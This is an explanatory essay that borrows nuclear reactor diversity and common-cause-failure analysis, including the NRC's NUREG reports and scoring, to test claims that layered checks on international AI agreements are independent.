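# Grading the independence of AI verification with reactor diversity scores

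## Shared failures and the claim that AI checks are independent

In arms control and in proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence, verification means checking that every party follows the rules it has accepted. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same. They propose six kinds of check, from security features inside AI chips to whistleblower programmes, and call them "largely independent". A cheating state would have to defeat independent checks separately, but one trick may defeat several checks that share a weakness.

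Nuclear engineers have worked on the same problem for decades. Reactors have backup safety systems, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, asks whether a backup differs enough from the primary system that a single hidden defect will not disable both. Two reports for the NRC, NUREG/CR-6303 (1994) and NUREG/CR-7007 (2010), list the kinds of difference that count, and NUREG/CR-7007 also turns the list into a score with a pass mark.

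### What an AI agreement would have to check

Training a frontier AI model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. The amount of computation, or compute, used in training is a rough proxy for what the model will be able to do, so an agreement to limit AI could limit large training runs. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of a 2024 paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, lists three things that governments might want to verify: where the AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for large-scale training, and what the finished models can do. Some methods are old-fashioned, such as sending inspectors to a data centre to count the chips and put up cameras. Others need better hardware, such as chips secure enough to provide trustworthy attestation, a signed statement of a chip's hardware and the software it is running.

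In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement between the United States and China. Each side must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allow it to be monitored. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat compares reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and asks for access to a site when the evidence suggests cheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, go further, proposing an agreement in which a coalition led by the same two countries would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties do not trust one another.

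Every known way of checking that a party keeps an agreement has weaknesses. Security features on a chip provide little assurance if the supplier is untrustworthy, and a whistleblower programme fails if everyone who knows of the violation keeps quiet. Some proposals therefore combine several of these checks, called verification layers. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and the others reinforce it.

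Layered verification adds less protection than expected when the layers share the same gaps. MIRI's researchers point out that monitoring large data centres gives a cheat a reason to spread a training run over many small ones. Suppose the monitors have installed both chip logging and power meters, but only in the large centres. Both would miss that run, even though the two devices have almost nothing in common. Layers that rely on people can share gaps too. A whistleblower hotline and staff interviews both work poorly when the accomplices are few and loyal.

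### Redundancy, diversity and two kinds of independence

A traveller with an early flight sets two alarm clocks of the same model. This is redundancy, which means having more than one system able to do the job, whether or not the systems differ. If both clocks run off one wall socket, a power cut silences both. Running them on separate batteries makes them independent in the engineering sense, meaning they have no connection or shared resource through which the failure of one could reach the other. But if the maker's software mishandles the change to summer time, both clocks still ring an hour late. Engineers call this a common-cause failure ("common-mode failure" in older texts), in which several systems fail from one shared cause.

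The usual defence is diversity, which means using systems that differ in technology, maker, measured quantity or logic to keep one defect from disabling both. A wind-up clock beside the digital one would have rung on time, as long as the traveller had moved its hands forward.

In probability theory, independence has a stricter meaning. Two systems fail independently if the probability that both fail is no higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities. The digital clock and the wind-up clock share no parts, maker or mechanism, but a traveller who has misread the ticket will set both for the wrong hour. So independence in the engineering sense does not guarantee independence in probability. Diversity brings systems closer to probabilistic independence, but how much closer is hard to know beforehand. For software, *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, a paper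 from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, describes the independence gained by varying the programs or their inputs as "typically, limited".

The reactor trip breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey are a real case of shared failure. These switches shut the reactor down by cutting the power that holds up its control rods. According to Wyman and Johnson's *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (1997), a modification gave the breakers a spring, held back by an energised coil, that was supposed to open the switch when the voltage fell. The pivots did not get the lubrication they needed, and the spring was too weak to overcome the friction. The breakers were redundant but lacked diversity, since they all used this mechanism, and none of them would trip on low voltage.

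Wyman and Johnson also describe a fault at boiling-water reactors, where water left standing in the volume that receives discharge from the control rod drives could keep the rods from going in. In one event, 76 of 185 supposedly independent rods failed to insert fully. In their view, such hardware faults had usually been survivable, partly because wear and manufacturing differ from unit to unit. These differences spread the failures out in time, so they look random and the redundant units seldom all fail at once. Software lacks this protection because identical programs that receive the same inputs at the same moment reach the same bug together. At the Turkey Point plant in Florida, several redundant controllers ran the sequencer for the emergency electrical loads, and a bug kept them in self-test mode when the sequencer was needed. Staff found the bug during a test, before it caused any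 harm. Wyman and Johnson add that very good quality control can make the problem worse, because it makes the copies more alike.

The NRC has been concerned about common-cause failure throughout its licensing history, but computers made the problem more pressing. The National Academies' *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) warns that digital components can invalidate the assumptions about independence on which a plant's original licence rested, which would require redoing the safety evaluation.

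### What a small shared cause does to the odds

Suppose three verification layers each miss a certain violation with probability 0.1. If the misses are statistically independent, all three miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now let 5% of each layer's misses come from a cause common to all three. That cause operates with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and whenever it does, every layer misses. The other misses, with probability 0.095 for each layer, are still independent, and they coincide with probability 0.095³, about 0.0009. The total is about 0.0059, nearly six times the figure for independent layers. Reliability engineers call the 5% share the beta factor, β. For *n* layers that each miss with probability *p*, the formula is

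P(all miss) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

The sum counts twice the rare case in which the common cause and a coincidence occur together, an error too small to matter here. With *p* = 0.1 the formula gives these results:

| Share of misses from a common cause (β) | Three layers all miss | Six layers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 5% | 0.0059 | 0.0050 |
| 20% | 0.0205 | 0.0200 |

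The number of layers appears only in the second term, so adding layers reduces the chance that they all miss by coincidence but not the chance that they all miss from a common cause. With a beta factor of 5%, going from three layers to six lowers the probability of a complete miss from 0.0059 to 0.0050. Someone who assumed independence would expect a thousandfold drop, to one in a million, which is about 5,000 times too low. Better layers help only roughly in proportion to their improvement. If each layer missed half as often, the three-layer probability would fall to about 0.0026.

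The model is crude because it assumes a single cause that strikes every layer or none, whereas a real weakness might disable two layers out of six. The 5% is also only an illustration, since layers that nobody has built have no failure record from which to estimate a beta factor. Shared weaknesses still matter in practice. Daley argues that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, such as how fast a country can mobilise its computing power. A government that accepts a fourth layer may give away such information and gain almost no assurance if the layer shares its main weakness with the first three.

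### AI verification in December 2026

No layered system for verifying an international AI agreement appears to be in operation, and existing agreements are limited. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House had not said what would count as an incident. She also quoted Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warning against any drift from dialogue "toward global governance".

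In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the deal, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention any way to verify it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

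Outside audits have come further, within the United States. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord in September, and in early December they agreed dates for carrying it out. Each is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House describes the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

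Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) described the accord as four layers of oversight, which can be doubted for the same reason as the international ones. The company forms the team and hires the auditor, and the committee is part of the company's board. If they all work from the company's records, one incomplete set could mislead them all.

State law has more force. Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, mandates yearly independent audits of the safety practices behind frontier models, as Edinger (2026) explained before the signing in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An audit of a developer's safety practices does not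 by itself show a foreign government how the developer has used its chips. Lifland's (2026) proposal in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* comes closer to doing that. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research and serving customers, and third-party auditors would verify the reports.

The technology for the international case is still being developed. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, profiled the small group of engineers working on it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that verifying rules on data-centre AI could be possible within a few years, given serious effort, but would require special-purpose hardware inside data centres and a further data centre that both sides have verified. Baker and colleagues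 expect that people-based checks could give some assurance with little preparation, and that a cheat could probably get round the chip-based and device-based checks until research advances considerably. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, wrote in late November that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. A week later, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, wrote in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy.

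### Borrowing the reactor score

Negotiators who hear that a set of AI checks is largely independent will therefore have only the checks' designs, and no operating history, to test the claim against. The reactor score is a way of judging designs by listing how they differ. The question is whether it can grade a claim that AI verification layers are independent.

Even with a sound grade, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government based its number on a political judgement about how much doubt to tolerate, not on seismology.

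A brief web search found no one who has applied either NUREG report to AI verification, so the application is worked out here. The closest match was *Scenario 4*, a page on a personal website about AI in a nuclear plant. In the scenario, one AI model recommends a safety-significant action, and a second model from a different provider analyses the same plant data without seeing the recommendation. The design is meant to test whether using different models yields independent judgements, but it does not include a score.

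## The 1994 reactor method and its six kinds of diversity

### From one reactor design to a general method

NUREG/CR-6303 grew out of the review of RESAR-414, a standard design for a large pressurised-water reactor. Westinghouse applied for preliminary approval of the design in the late 1970s. A reactor's protection system has two main jobs. It shuts the reactor down quickly by inserting the control rods, which is called a trip or scram, and it starts the engineered safety features, such as emergency cooling. In RESAR-414 one programmable digital system did both. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Westinghouse Electric Corporation Reference Safety Analysis Report, RESAR-414* (1978) recommended that the NRC's staff closely examine possible harmful interactions between the control, scram and safety-feature functions.

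The staff published their assessment, NUREG-0493, in March 1979. Supposedly separate systems could fail together in too many ways to analyse each one, so the staff asked whether the plant's lines of defence were separate and different enough for the plant to survive a shared failure, whatever its cause.

In a May 1979 letter in the NRC's files, S. J. Ditto of Oak Ridge National Laboratory objected that the lines of defence in RESAR-414 shared sensors. NUREG-0493 treated neutron flux and the temperature rise of the coolant as diverse signals that could independently reveal excess power. Ditto replied that their independence depended on how engineers calibrated the flux channels, and called such diversity "sometimes fictional". If engineers calibrate the flux channels against the temperature measurement, for example, an error in that measurement carries over to the flux reading.

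In the early 1990s reactor makers proposed new designs that relied heavily on computers, and analysts applied NUREG-0493 or its principles to four of them. The NRC's staff also drafted a general policy. The staff had written that nobody could quantify the reliability of high-integrity software, so safety-critical software needed a backup, and their draft called for one that was not computer-based. Brinkman (1992), responding for the reactor maker ABB Combustion Engineering in *System 80+ Diversity for Digital Instrumentation Systems*, proposed the words "simple, proven" instead, so that the policy would specify what the backup had to do and leave the choice of hardware to the designer.

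In July 1993 the commissioners who head the NRC approved a position with four points:

1. The applicant must assess the diversity and defence in depth of the proposed instrumentation and control system, and show that it has dealt adequately with vulnerabilities to common-cause failure.
2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common-cause failure together with each event in the plant's accident analysis, using realistic assumptions, and demonstrate adequate diversity for each event.
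3. If a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, a diverse means must perform the same function or a different one. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable the diverse means as well. A system outside the safety category may serve if its quality is sufficient.
4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions, independent of the safety computers and diverse from them.

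The commissioners had softened the staff's proposal. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, they allowed realistic assumptions because common-cause failures are beyond the events that plant designers must normally plan for. They also stopped requiring the manual controls to be safety-grade, and reduced detailed requirements, such as hardwiring, to general guidance.

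Preckshot, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, set out the method for this assessment in December 1994 in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303). He rewrote NUREG-0493 as 14 guidelines that would fit any design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) still lists the report as useful guidance.

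### Dividing the system into blocks

An analyst using the method looks for places where a common-cause failure would leave the plant without protection. Preckshot advises considering too many possible failures rather than too few, because the decision whether to repair those places comes later.

The analyst first redraws the protection system as a set of connected blocks. A block is the smallest part of the system whose internal failures, including software errors, can credibly be assumed not to spread to other equipment. Typical blocks are a computer, a local area network or a programmable logic controller. A block can be hardware alone but not software alone, because one faulty routine can corrupt other data and bring down the whole computer.

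Failures can spread between blocks physically or logically. Physical spread, for instance through a power surge, is well understood, and engineers prevent it with distance, electrical isolation, shielding and separate power supplies. Logical spread is harder to rule out. One computer may send data that another cannot handle, or fail to send data that another is waiting for. Preckshot therefore looks for one-way communication, no shared memory, checks on all incoming data, and software that keeps working whatever happens on the network. If two blocks can still affect each other through their connections, the analyst must merge them into one.

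Block size also matters. Wyman and Johnson note that large blocks make the analysis simple but much too harsh, while small ones make it too complex to finish in a reasonable time. Newer technology has made the choice harder because, as Muhlheim and Wood (2016) explain in *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures*, a smart sensor combines sensing, processing and communication in one device, so it is hard to say where a block ends. They recommend working with whole functions instead of components.

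### Deciding which blocks are identical

The analyst next decides which blocks to treat as identical. Two blocks count as identical, even if they differ in some respects, when the likelihood that a common-cause failure affects both "is not acceptably low". The analyst cannot multiply the failure probabilities of such blocks to get the probability that the system fails, because the blocks are not statistically independent.

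Preckshot illustrates the decision with a pressurised-water reactor design whose protection system consisted of many similar-looking computers. Each computer was a set of standard circuit cards plugged into one bus, the shared wiring through which the cards communicate. The analysts treated each computer as one block because they assumed that a fault in any card would make everything on that bus fail.

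The analysts then counted two blocks as distinct only if they differed significantly in parameters, dynamics and logic. Computers that sensed different quantities and combined them by different logic met this standard, even though they used the same kind of cards and the same operating system. The analysts reasoned that the programs would differ in timing and logic because their inputs and processing code differed. The protection system also had several redundant divisions, each a separate copy of the whole system. Corresponding computers in different divisions did not meet the standard because they had the same functions, the same hardware and similar inputs, so one software error could be present in all of them.

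The first of these judgements rests on an assumption, not on failure data. If the assumption is wrong, the analyst will treat two blocks as diverse, never examine their joint failure, and report more protection than the plant has.

### Assuming the worst and testing what remains

After sorting the blocks, the analyst assumes that all the blocks in one identical set fail together, in every redundant division. The analyst treats each failed block as a black box whose outputs take the most damaging credible values, regardless of its inputs. A failed module stays in whichever state, on or off, keeps it from tripping the reactor. Watchdog timers, which are meant to detect when a computer stops working, detect nothing. Self-testing software detects only the malfunctions that its designers foresaw. The blocks downstream still work correctly, but they act on the false signals they receive.

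The failures can begin at different times and stay hidden for months, as long as no inspection finds them before an emergency reveals them all. The analyst considers the failure of one set of identical blocks at a time, until every set on the list has been covered.

The remaining question is whether the rest of the plant can cope. Preckshot sorts its instruments and controls into four echelons of defence:

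- The control system keeps the reactor within its normal range and deals with most disturbances.
- The reactor trip system shuts the reactor down when the control system fails to contain a disturbance.
- The engineered safety features actuation system starts emergency cooling and protects the barriers that hold in radioactive material: the fuel cladding, the reactor vessel and the containment building.
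- The monitoring and indication system gives operators the displays and manual controls they need to act themselves. It is the slowest echelon and the most flexible, since people can respond to events that no designer foresaw.

The echelons normally act in roughly this order, but an analyst may also count on the control system to make up for a failure in the two automatic safety echelons, provided the failure has not disabled the control system too. All four echelons depend on sensors, and a faulty sensor shared by two of them could cause a disturbance through one and block the response through the other. The analyst therefore checks that interconnections leave at least two of the four echelons unimpaired.

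The analyst repeats the test for each of the 20 or 30 events in the plant's accident analysis, from a lost power supply to a broken coolant pipe. For events likely to occur during the plant's life, the calculated radiation dose must not exceed 10% of the regulatory limit, and the boundary that holds the coolant must remain intact. For rarer accidents, the dose may reach the full limit, but the coolant boundary and the containment must both remain intact.

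A sample chart for a pressurised-water reactor shows how the result depends on which part fails. If one group of trip computers fails in every division, the reactor still trips on a high water level in the steam generators or on high neutron flux. If the global trip subsystem fails in every division, only the manual trip remains. The analyst may count the manual trip if the failure has not impaired the operators' controls or displays, and if the operators have enough information and time to act and to correct their likely mistakes.

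The applicant may correct a weakness or document a reason for leaving it alone. Many of the apparent weaknesses in Preckshot's examples later disappeared, either because the analysts had worked from incomplete design information or because the designers made changes.

### The six attributes and their ranked criteria

NUREG/CR-7007 later turned one part of the method, deciding whether two blocks are diverse, into a score. According to Muhlheim and Wood, NUREG-0493 had four kinds of diversity. Preckshot's report has six, which it calls attributes, and lists criteria under each in decreasing order of effect.

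| Attribute | Criteria, strongest first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Different technologies<br>2. Different approaches within one technology<br>3. Different architectures, meaning the arrangement and connection of components | An analogue circuit backs up a digital one |
| Equipment | 1. Different manufacturers, fundamentally different designs<br>2. Same manufacturer, fundamentally different designs<br>3. Different manufacturers, same design<br>4. Different versions of the same design | One computer has an Intel 80X86 processor and the other a Motorola 68000 |
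| Functional | 1. Different underlying mechanisms<br>2. Different purpose, function, control logic or means of actuation<br>3. Different response times | One system inserts control rods and the other injects boron, which absorbs neutrons |
| Human | 1. Different design companies<br>2. Different engineering management teams in one company<br>3. Different designers, engineers or programmers<br>4. Different testers, installers or certification staff | Two companies design the two systems |
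| Signal | 1. Different quantities, sensed by different physical effects<br>2. Different quantities, sensed by the same physical effect<br>3. The same quantity, sensed by a separate set of similar sensors | One system measures pressure and the other neutron flux |
| Software | 1. Different algorithms, logic and program architecture<br>2. Different timing or order of execution<br>3. Different operating systems<br>4. Different programming languages | Two separately designed programs each compute when to trip the reactor |

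For computer equipment, Preckshot also considers the processor's architecture and version, the design of the circuit boards and the type of bus.

The equipment ranking gives more weight to differences in design than to differences in manufacturer. Two fundamentally different machines from one manufacturer rank above the same machine from two manufacturers, because a defect in a shared design will be present whoever builds it.

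Pressure and water level are different quantities, but plants often measure both with differential pressure sensors. A weakness in that type of sensor could falsify both readings, so the pair ranks below pressure and neutron flux for signal diversity. Signal diversity also helps when an accident changes the conditions around an instrument so that it gives a misleading reading. Careful work on the computers can't prevent this, and nobody can predict every case, but a second quantity measured in another way may still reveal the emergency.

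Human diversity starts with the company because management controls engineers' resources and the culture they work in. Using different programmers may not help much if they work under the same poor management. Preckshot considers the relative importance of human diversity harder to assess than that of the other five attributes.

Programming language ranks last among the software criteria because modern languages offer much the same features, and changing the language has little effect on a program's logic or timing. Preckshot cautions that even the stronger software criteria may not prevent different programmers from making similar mistakes. The sparse data then available, from an experiment by Knight and Leveson, suggested that they do so too often.

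The functional attribute covers systems that do physically different things but have overlapping safety effects. It once included a weaker form called aspect diversity, in which one relay trips the reactor by switching on and another by switching off. Engineers found that this helped less than they had supposed, even with relays. In a digital system, a programmer can create the same difference with a single instruction that reverses a signal, and so claim diversity with very little work.

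### Combining the attributes

The method ranks criteria only within each attribute. It does not rank the strongest human criterion against the strongest signal criterion, for example, because Preckshot thinks the importance of each attribute depends on the situation. Wyman and Johnson, however, call functional and signal diversity "particularly strong".

Preckshot does give rules for three common comparisons between computer-based protection systems and their possible backups:

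- **Analogue against digital.** Design diversity makes the clearest distinction, and an analyst would easily accept a non-digital subsystem as a diverse alternative to a digital one.
- **Two digital systems from different manufacturers.** Different computer equipment from different manufacturers would count as diverse, provided that there is also either some functional and signal diversity or some software diversity.
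- **Two digital systems from one developer, on similar equipment.** Software diversity would probably be necessary, together with either functional or signal diversity.

Suppose one company builds two trip computers on similar hardware and writes a different program for each. If both trip the reactor based on pressure, they have software diversity but lack the functional or signal diversity that the third rule also requires. If the second computer uses neutron flux instead, the pair probably qualifies.

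The second rule is easier to satisfy, since two manufacturers will often write their own programs anyway. This is a weakness if separately written programs share faults. In 1996 the NRC issued even looser guidelines, under which two digital systems that performed the same function were presumed adequately diverse if they came from different vendors. A National Academies committee criticised these guidelines a year later. It accepted that different functions could be an effective source of diversity, but did not think that different vendors, design teams or programming languages were likely to be effective when the systems performed the same function. The same objection applies to Preckshot's second rule whenever an applicant relies on software diversity alone to complete the case.

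### When a difference does not count

Preckshot repeatedly warns against assuming that systems are as different as they appear. Computers from different manufacturers may contain the same chips. In the most extreme case, two suppliers buy the same circuit boards from a third company, relabel them and sell them as their own. Two different types of computer may also run the same program.

A shared operating system can make two programs fail together even if the programs have no fault in common. Preckshot would disregard this risk only if the operating system was very simple, essentially a small set of subroutines that the safety program calls. The analysts who assessed the pressurised-water design relied on this exception, and stated that their assumption would no longer hold if the vendor used a complex multitasking system. An operating system also does not reliably separate two programs on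 one computer, because the separation is only as dependable as the operating system itself.

Diversity can also reduce quality. A company with little experience of reactor protection may be a different designer, but it may also make basic errors that an experienced company would avoid. An applicant who hires such a company can claim human diversity but may get a worse backup.

The most important condition is that the systems be independent in the engineering sense. Preckshot writes, "Diversity cannot be considered in the absence of independence". If two systems are not independent, the analyst assumes that they fail together, however different they are. For example, an analogue circuit and a digital computer use different technology, but if they share a power supply, both stop when it fails.

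Independent systems also need diversity. Preckshot describes physical and electrical independence as "the beginning, not the end" of the concern, because separate systems can still share a design error, a hostile environment or a maintenance mistake. Diversity is meant to protect against causes of failure that engineers have not identified and so cannot design against.

The six attributes also overlap. Choosing a different processor architecture is an equipment difference, but it also forces programmers to use different compilers and other supporting software. Preckshot separates the attributes for convenience and states that they are not independent. Someone who simply counted differences could therefore count one decision several times.

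### A documented argument instead of a score

Preckshot assigns no number to any attribute or criterion and sets no total that a design must reach. The method's only numerical limits are radiation doses, which apply to what happens to the plant rather than to how much two systems differ. The applicant must document the basis for each claimed difference, with arguments or supporting data, and then argue that the combination is sufficient, and a reviewer can dispute each step.

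The quality of the result depends heavily on who does the analysis. Wyman and Johnson describe the method as advisory and concede that decisions about diversity are "not particularly objective" and rely on engineering judgement. They add that an analysis by people who do not thoroughly understand the system may be worse than useless, and that it is much more often too optimistic than too severe.

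Other regulators have doubted that diversity can be measured. The National Academies cite guidelines used by the US Federal Aviation Administration, which state that the degree of dissimilarity between software versions, and so the protection it gives, is "not usually measurable". Aircraft makers therefore usually treat multiple versions as extra protection for software that has already met its required standard.

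The table contains 21 ranked criteria. Applicants can combine these in so many ways that Muhlheim and Wood found the reactor guidance very difficult to use as an assessment tool. An analyst could use it to find where a plant needed more diversity, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory observed in NUREG/CR-7007 that no definitive guidance specified how much would be enough. The laboratory's answer included numerical weights for the criteria.

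## How reactor licensing treats diversity and the score today

### A score that cannot stand alone

NUREG/CR-7007 reduces a design's diversity to one number. On a worksheet, an analyst adds up weighted points for the differences between two systems, then divides the total by 271, the average for 15 surveyed strategies, or combinations of differences. The pass mark is 1.0. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff follow Branch Technical Position 7-19 when reviewing a plant's defences against common-cause failure. Revision 9 of those instructions, issued in May 2024, describes NUREG/CR-7007 as useful but warns that its scoring method "has not been benchmarked" and that no applicant should rely on the score alone to show adequate diversity.

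To benchmark the diversity score against known outcomes, someone would have to count how often pairs of systems failed together and check that high-scoring pairs did so less often. Until then, an applicant can use the score to support other arguments, but a reviewer has no evidence that a design scoring 1.2 is safer than one scoring 0.9.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added the warning years after the score appeared. Its July 2012 revision listed Preckshot's 1994 report as relevant guidance but left out NUREG/CR-7007, and so did an August 2015 draft. The warning was in place by the January 2020 draft, and the staff kept it word for word in the final Revision 8 of January 2021 and in Revision 9.

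Commenters did not dispute the warning. The staff received eight letters on the 2020 draft and answered them in the NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19*. Ken Scarola of Nuclear Automation Engineering annotated the draft in detail, including the passages before and after the warning, but did not mark the warning. The commenters may have agreed with it, or perhaps nobody planned to rely on the score.

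The staff and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, also briefed a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) on the August 2020 draft, and the full ACRS reviewed the guidance at its 680th meeting. The committee speaks officially only through its published letters, so these briefings are not an endorsement of the score or the warning.

Scarola asked the NRC staff to define "adequate diversity". He proposed that diversity is adequate if it prevents a design defect shared by both parts of a system from being triggered in both at the same time. Under this test, two computers with the same bug could pass if the first failure was evident and the operators could correct it, or shut the plant down, before they needed the second computer. The NRC declined to adopt any definition, because reviewers and designers need room for the details of each system.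 It is therefore also unlikely to define adequacy as a score of 1.0.

The binding federal rule requires designers to use techniques such as functional diversity "to the extent practical" to prevent loss of the protection function. It has no number either. Branch Technical Position 7-19 is not binding, but an applicant who departs from it must explain how the alternative meets the regulations.

### Five conditions for diversity inside one system

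In answering Scarola, the staff said that reviewers would look for an analysis comparable to the two NUREG reports. Revision 9's section on diversity within a digital system does not repeat that instruction. It has five acceptance criteria, and an applicant who meets them can drop the common-cause failure in question from the rest of the analysis:

1. Each diverse part of the system can perform each safety function without the others. The parts also differ enough to deal with unwanted actions as well as failures to act.
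2. The parts are diverse enough to do their job without relying on common components, and their hardware and software are not vulnerable to the same common-cause failures.
3. The parts do not share resources, such as power supplies, memory or communication modules, whose failure could stop a safety function or leave the plant in a condition that operators cannot reasonably mitigate. They also do not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all.
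4. Each part is reliable and available in the plant conditions in which it would be needed.
5. Periodic checks verify that each part still works.

The unwanted actions in the first criterion can do more harm than a complete failure. For example, a defect might start emergency cooling in only one division while the display shows that it has started in all of them. Operators may take longer to notice and correct this than if no cooling had started.

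Diversity needs independence, and the third criterion gives reviewers a way to check for it. The rule about tools covers connections other than wires and power supplies. Two controllers may have different processors, programs and makers, but if a technician loads the settings of both from the same laptop and its software corrupts a trip limit, both receive the wrong value. This can happen even if the controllers never exchange a signal while the plant is running.

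An applicant has to meet all five criteria, so no amount of diversity makes up for a shared power supply that can stop both parts. The 2010 worksheet instead adds up points, which lets a design make up for weak signal diversity with strong equipment diversity. A reviewer can check most of the criteria by examining drawings, procedures and test records. The second criterion is harder because someone still has to judge whether the parts are "sufficiently diverse", which the score was meant to determine.

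Even a design that meets all five could fail in other ways, because this guidance covers only design defects that stay hidden through development and testing. Scarola objected that a random fault in a shared processor or network is much more likely to disable several functions than any design defect. The staff agreed that such faults can cause common-cause failures, but replied that other guidance already covers them. Deliberate attack is another separate problem. So even within the NRC, showing that two systems are diverse enough is only part of showing that they will not fail together.

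### The EPR and its connected systems

Thomas Gurdziel, a member of the public, asked why the 2020 draft cited only American references, and suggested that the staff learn from other regulators, beginning with France's. The staff answered that NUREG/CR-7007 already drew on international standards. It also drew on foreign reactors, and one of its 15 strategies comes from Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, an EPR (a large pressurised-water reactor designed by the French company Areva).

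In November 2009, about three months before the NRC published NUREG/CR-7007, the British, French and Finnish nuclear regulators issued a joint statement about the EPR's instrumentation and control. Olkiluoto 3 and a French EPR at Flamanville were under construction, and the British regulator was assessing the design for future plants. The regulators found that the original design did not make the safety systems independent enough of the systems that run the plant in normal operation, because there were too many complex connections between them. They reasoned that a safety system has to protect the plant when a control system fails, so the two must not fail together.

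The protection system used a computer platform called Teleperm XS, while many of the control functions ran on a different one, Siemens's SPPA-T2000. An analyst listing differences would have found some to credit, but the regulators objected to the links between the platforms, through which a fault on one might have disturbed the other.

The utilities and Areva agreed to change the architecture, and the regulators accepted that the solutions might differ between countries. For the British version, the designers added a backup safety system that uses no computers. They also changed the protection system so that it could send data to less important systems but not receive data from them. In Finland, the regulator approved the overall architecture of Olkiluoto 3's control systems in 2014, more than four years after the joint statement.

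A U.S. federal design criterion addresses the same concern by limiting the connections between protection and control systems so that they do not significantly impair safety. The NRC has been more permissive about connections within the protection system. In the 2012 revision, its staff noted that the regulations did not require the reactor trip system and the system that starts the engineered safety features to be independent or diverse from each other, as long as the plant could withstand a shared failure.

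The EPR case weakens the pass mark because an average is a sensible standard only if the designs behind it were good enough, and three regulators were asking for changes to one of those designs while the report was being prepared. The case doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong. Olkiluoto 3 is only one of 15 strategies, and even if its total were 50 points above or below the average of 271, removing it would move the average by less than 4 points.

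The worksheet could not have revealed the problem, because it records how two systems differ, not how they are connected. An analyst applying Preckshot's rule would have found it, since the rule allows no credit for diversity between systems that are not independent. An analyst who starts with the worksheet and skips the independence check could give a high score to two systems that can cause each other to fail.

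### Testing and other substitutes for diversity

An applicant who cannot show enough diversity may instead try to show that the system contains no hidden defect. The NRC accepts testing as proof only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes. The tested system must also match the installed one.

Few devices are simple enough to test completely. A device with 20 on-off inputs has 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, which a machine can run through quickly. But there are about a trillion ways for one combination to follow another, and testing every longer sequence soon becomes infeasible. Inputs that vary continuously, such as temperature, add still more cases. Where complete testing is feasible, it gives stronger assurance than diversity because it removes the defect rather than relying on a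 second system to lack it. It is rarely feasible for a full protection system, and the NRC says that only relatively simple digital systems can be fully tested.

Applicants may also propose other kinds of measures. One example in Revision 9 is a watchdog timer that does not depend on the system's software and puts the equipment in a safe state when the computer stops responding. Preckshot told analysts to assume that watchdog timers detect nothing, but under the current guidance an applicant may argue that a particular timer would detect a particular failure. The applicant must identify the failure, explain how the measure prevents or limits it, and say how they will demonstrate its effectiveness.

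Scarola doubted that anything except diversity and testing could resolve a design defect, and asked the staff for an example. The staff conceded that they had approved only these two methods so far, but wanted to leave room for new ones. This flexibility lets a designer deal with a known weakness directly and cheaply, but a measure aimed at one cause does not protect against a cause that nobody has thought of.

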